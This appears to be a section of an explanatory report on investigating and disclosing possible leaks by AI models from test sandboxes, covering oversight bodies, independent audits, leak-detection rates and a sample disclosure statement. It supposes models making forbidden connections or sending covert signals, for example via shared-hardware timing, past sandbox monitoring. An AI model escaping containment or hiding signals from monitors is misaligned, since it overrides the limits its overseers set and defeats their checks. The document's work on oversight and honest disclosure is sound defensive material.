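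Legal power is of limited use without people who can interpret the records. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the OpenAI incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in groups such as METR. According to Rep. Lieu's office, six House members from both parties proposed a narrower measure days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce.

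A mandatory review would address the objection that companies choose their own reviewers, but it would not supply missing evidence. In the September example, an investigator with a subpoena could get every log and still find no record of writes to the mirror's storage before September 12.

### Wording the public statement

Most readers will see only a sentence or two of the developer's evidence, and similar sentences can mean very different things.

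| Wording | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "We have no evidence of a leak." | Nobody has told the company's spokesperson about one. Perhaps nobody looked. |
| "We investigated and found no leak." | Somebody looked, but at unknown records and with unknown success. |
| "We searched the transcripts of these 1,286 runs and found no leak." | Which runs the search covered, but not how many leaks it would have missed. |
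| "We searched these 1,286 transcripts with a method that found 36 of 50 planted leaks, and found no real ones." | Roughly how far the result should lower the reader's own estimate of the chance of a leak. |
| "Outside reviewers found no leak." | Little, until the reader knows what they could see, ask and publish. |

Published statements mostly fall in the middle of this range. Anthropic's August statement that it had "found no examples", for instance, did not cover tests on a partner's machines. In September, Anthropic gave the number of transcripts it had searched and described both stages of the search. It did not say what share of planted leaks the search would find, so readers could not calculate how much the result proved.

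The developer in the September example could publish this:

> This statement (version 1, October 20, 2026) covers the 1,286 runs on the attached list, out of 2,400 test runs we carried out in September. We lack adequate records for the other 1,114 and make no claim about them. We searched the transcripts of the 1,286 runs for any connection, file or message that our published rules forbid, and found none. The same search found 36 of 50 leaks we had planted. Allowing for gaps in the transcripts, we estimate that it would have found about 70% of real leaks. If leaks occur independently, we are 95% confident that they affect no more than about 0.5% of such runs. A single fault affecting many runs could break that assumption, and our connection tests are the main evidence against such a fault. We did not look for signals sent by changing the speed of shared hardware. No outside reviewer has checked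 this statement. We will list and date every change to it.

This is much less reassuring than the developer's original announcement of "a secure sandbox with no internet access", and a press office might well object to publishing the number 1,114. But a partner can see that its 400 runs are missing and offer its network logs, and a regulator can ask for the list. If the developer learns in November that the package mirror had an exploitable flaw throughout September, it should disclose this in the first paragraph of version 2, even if there is no sign that any model used the flaw.
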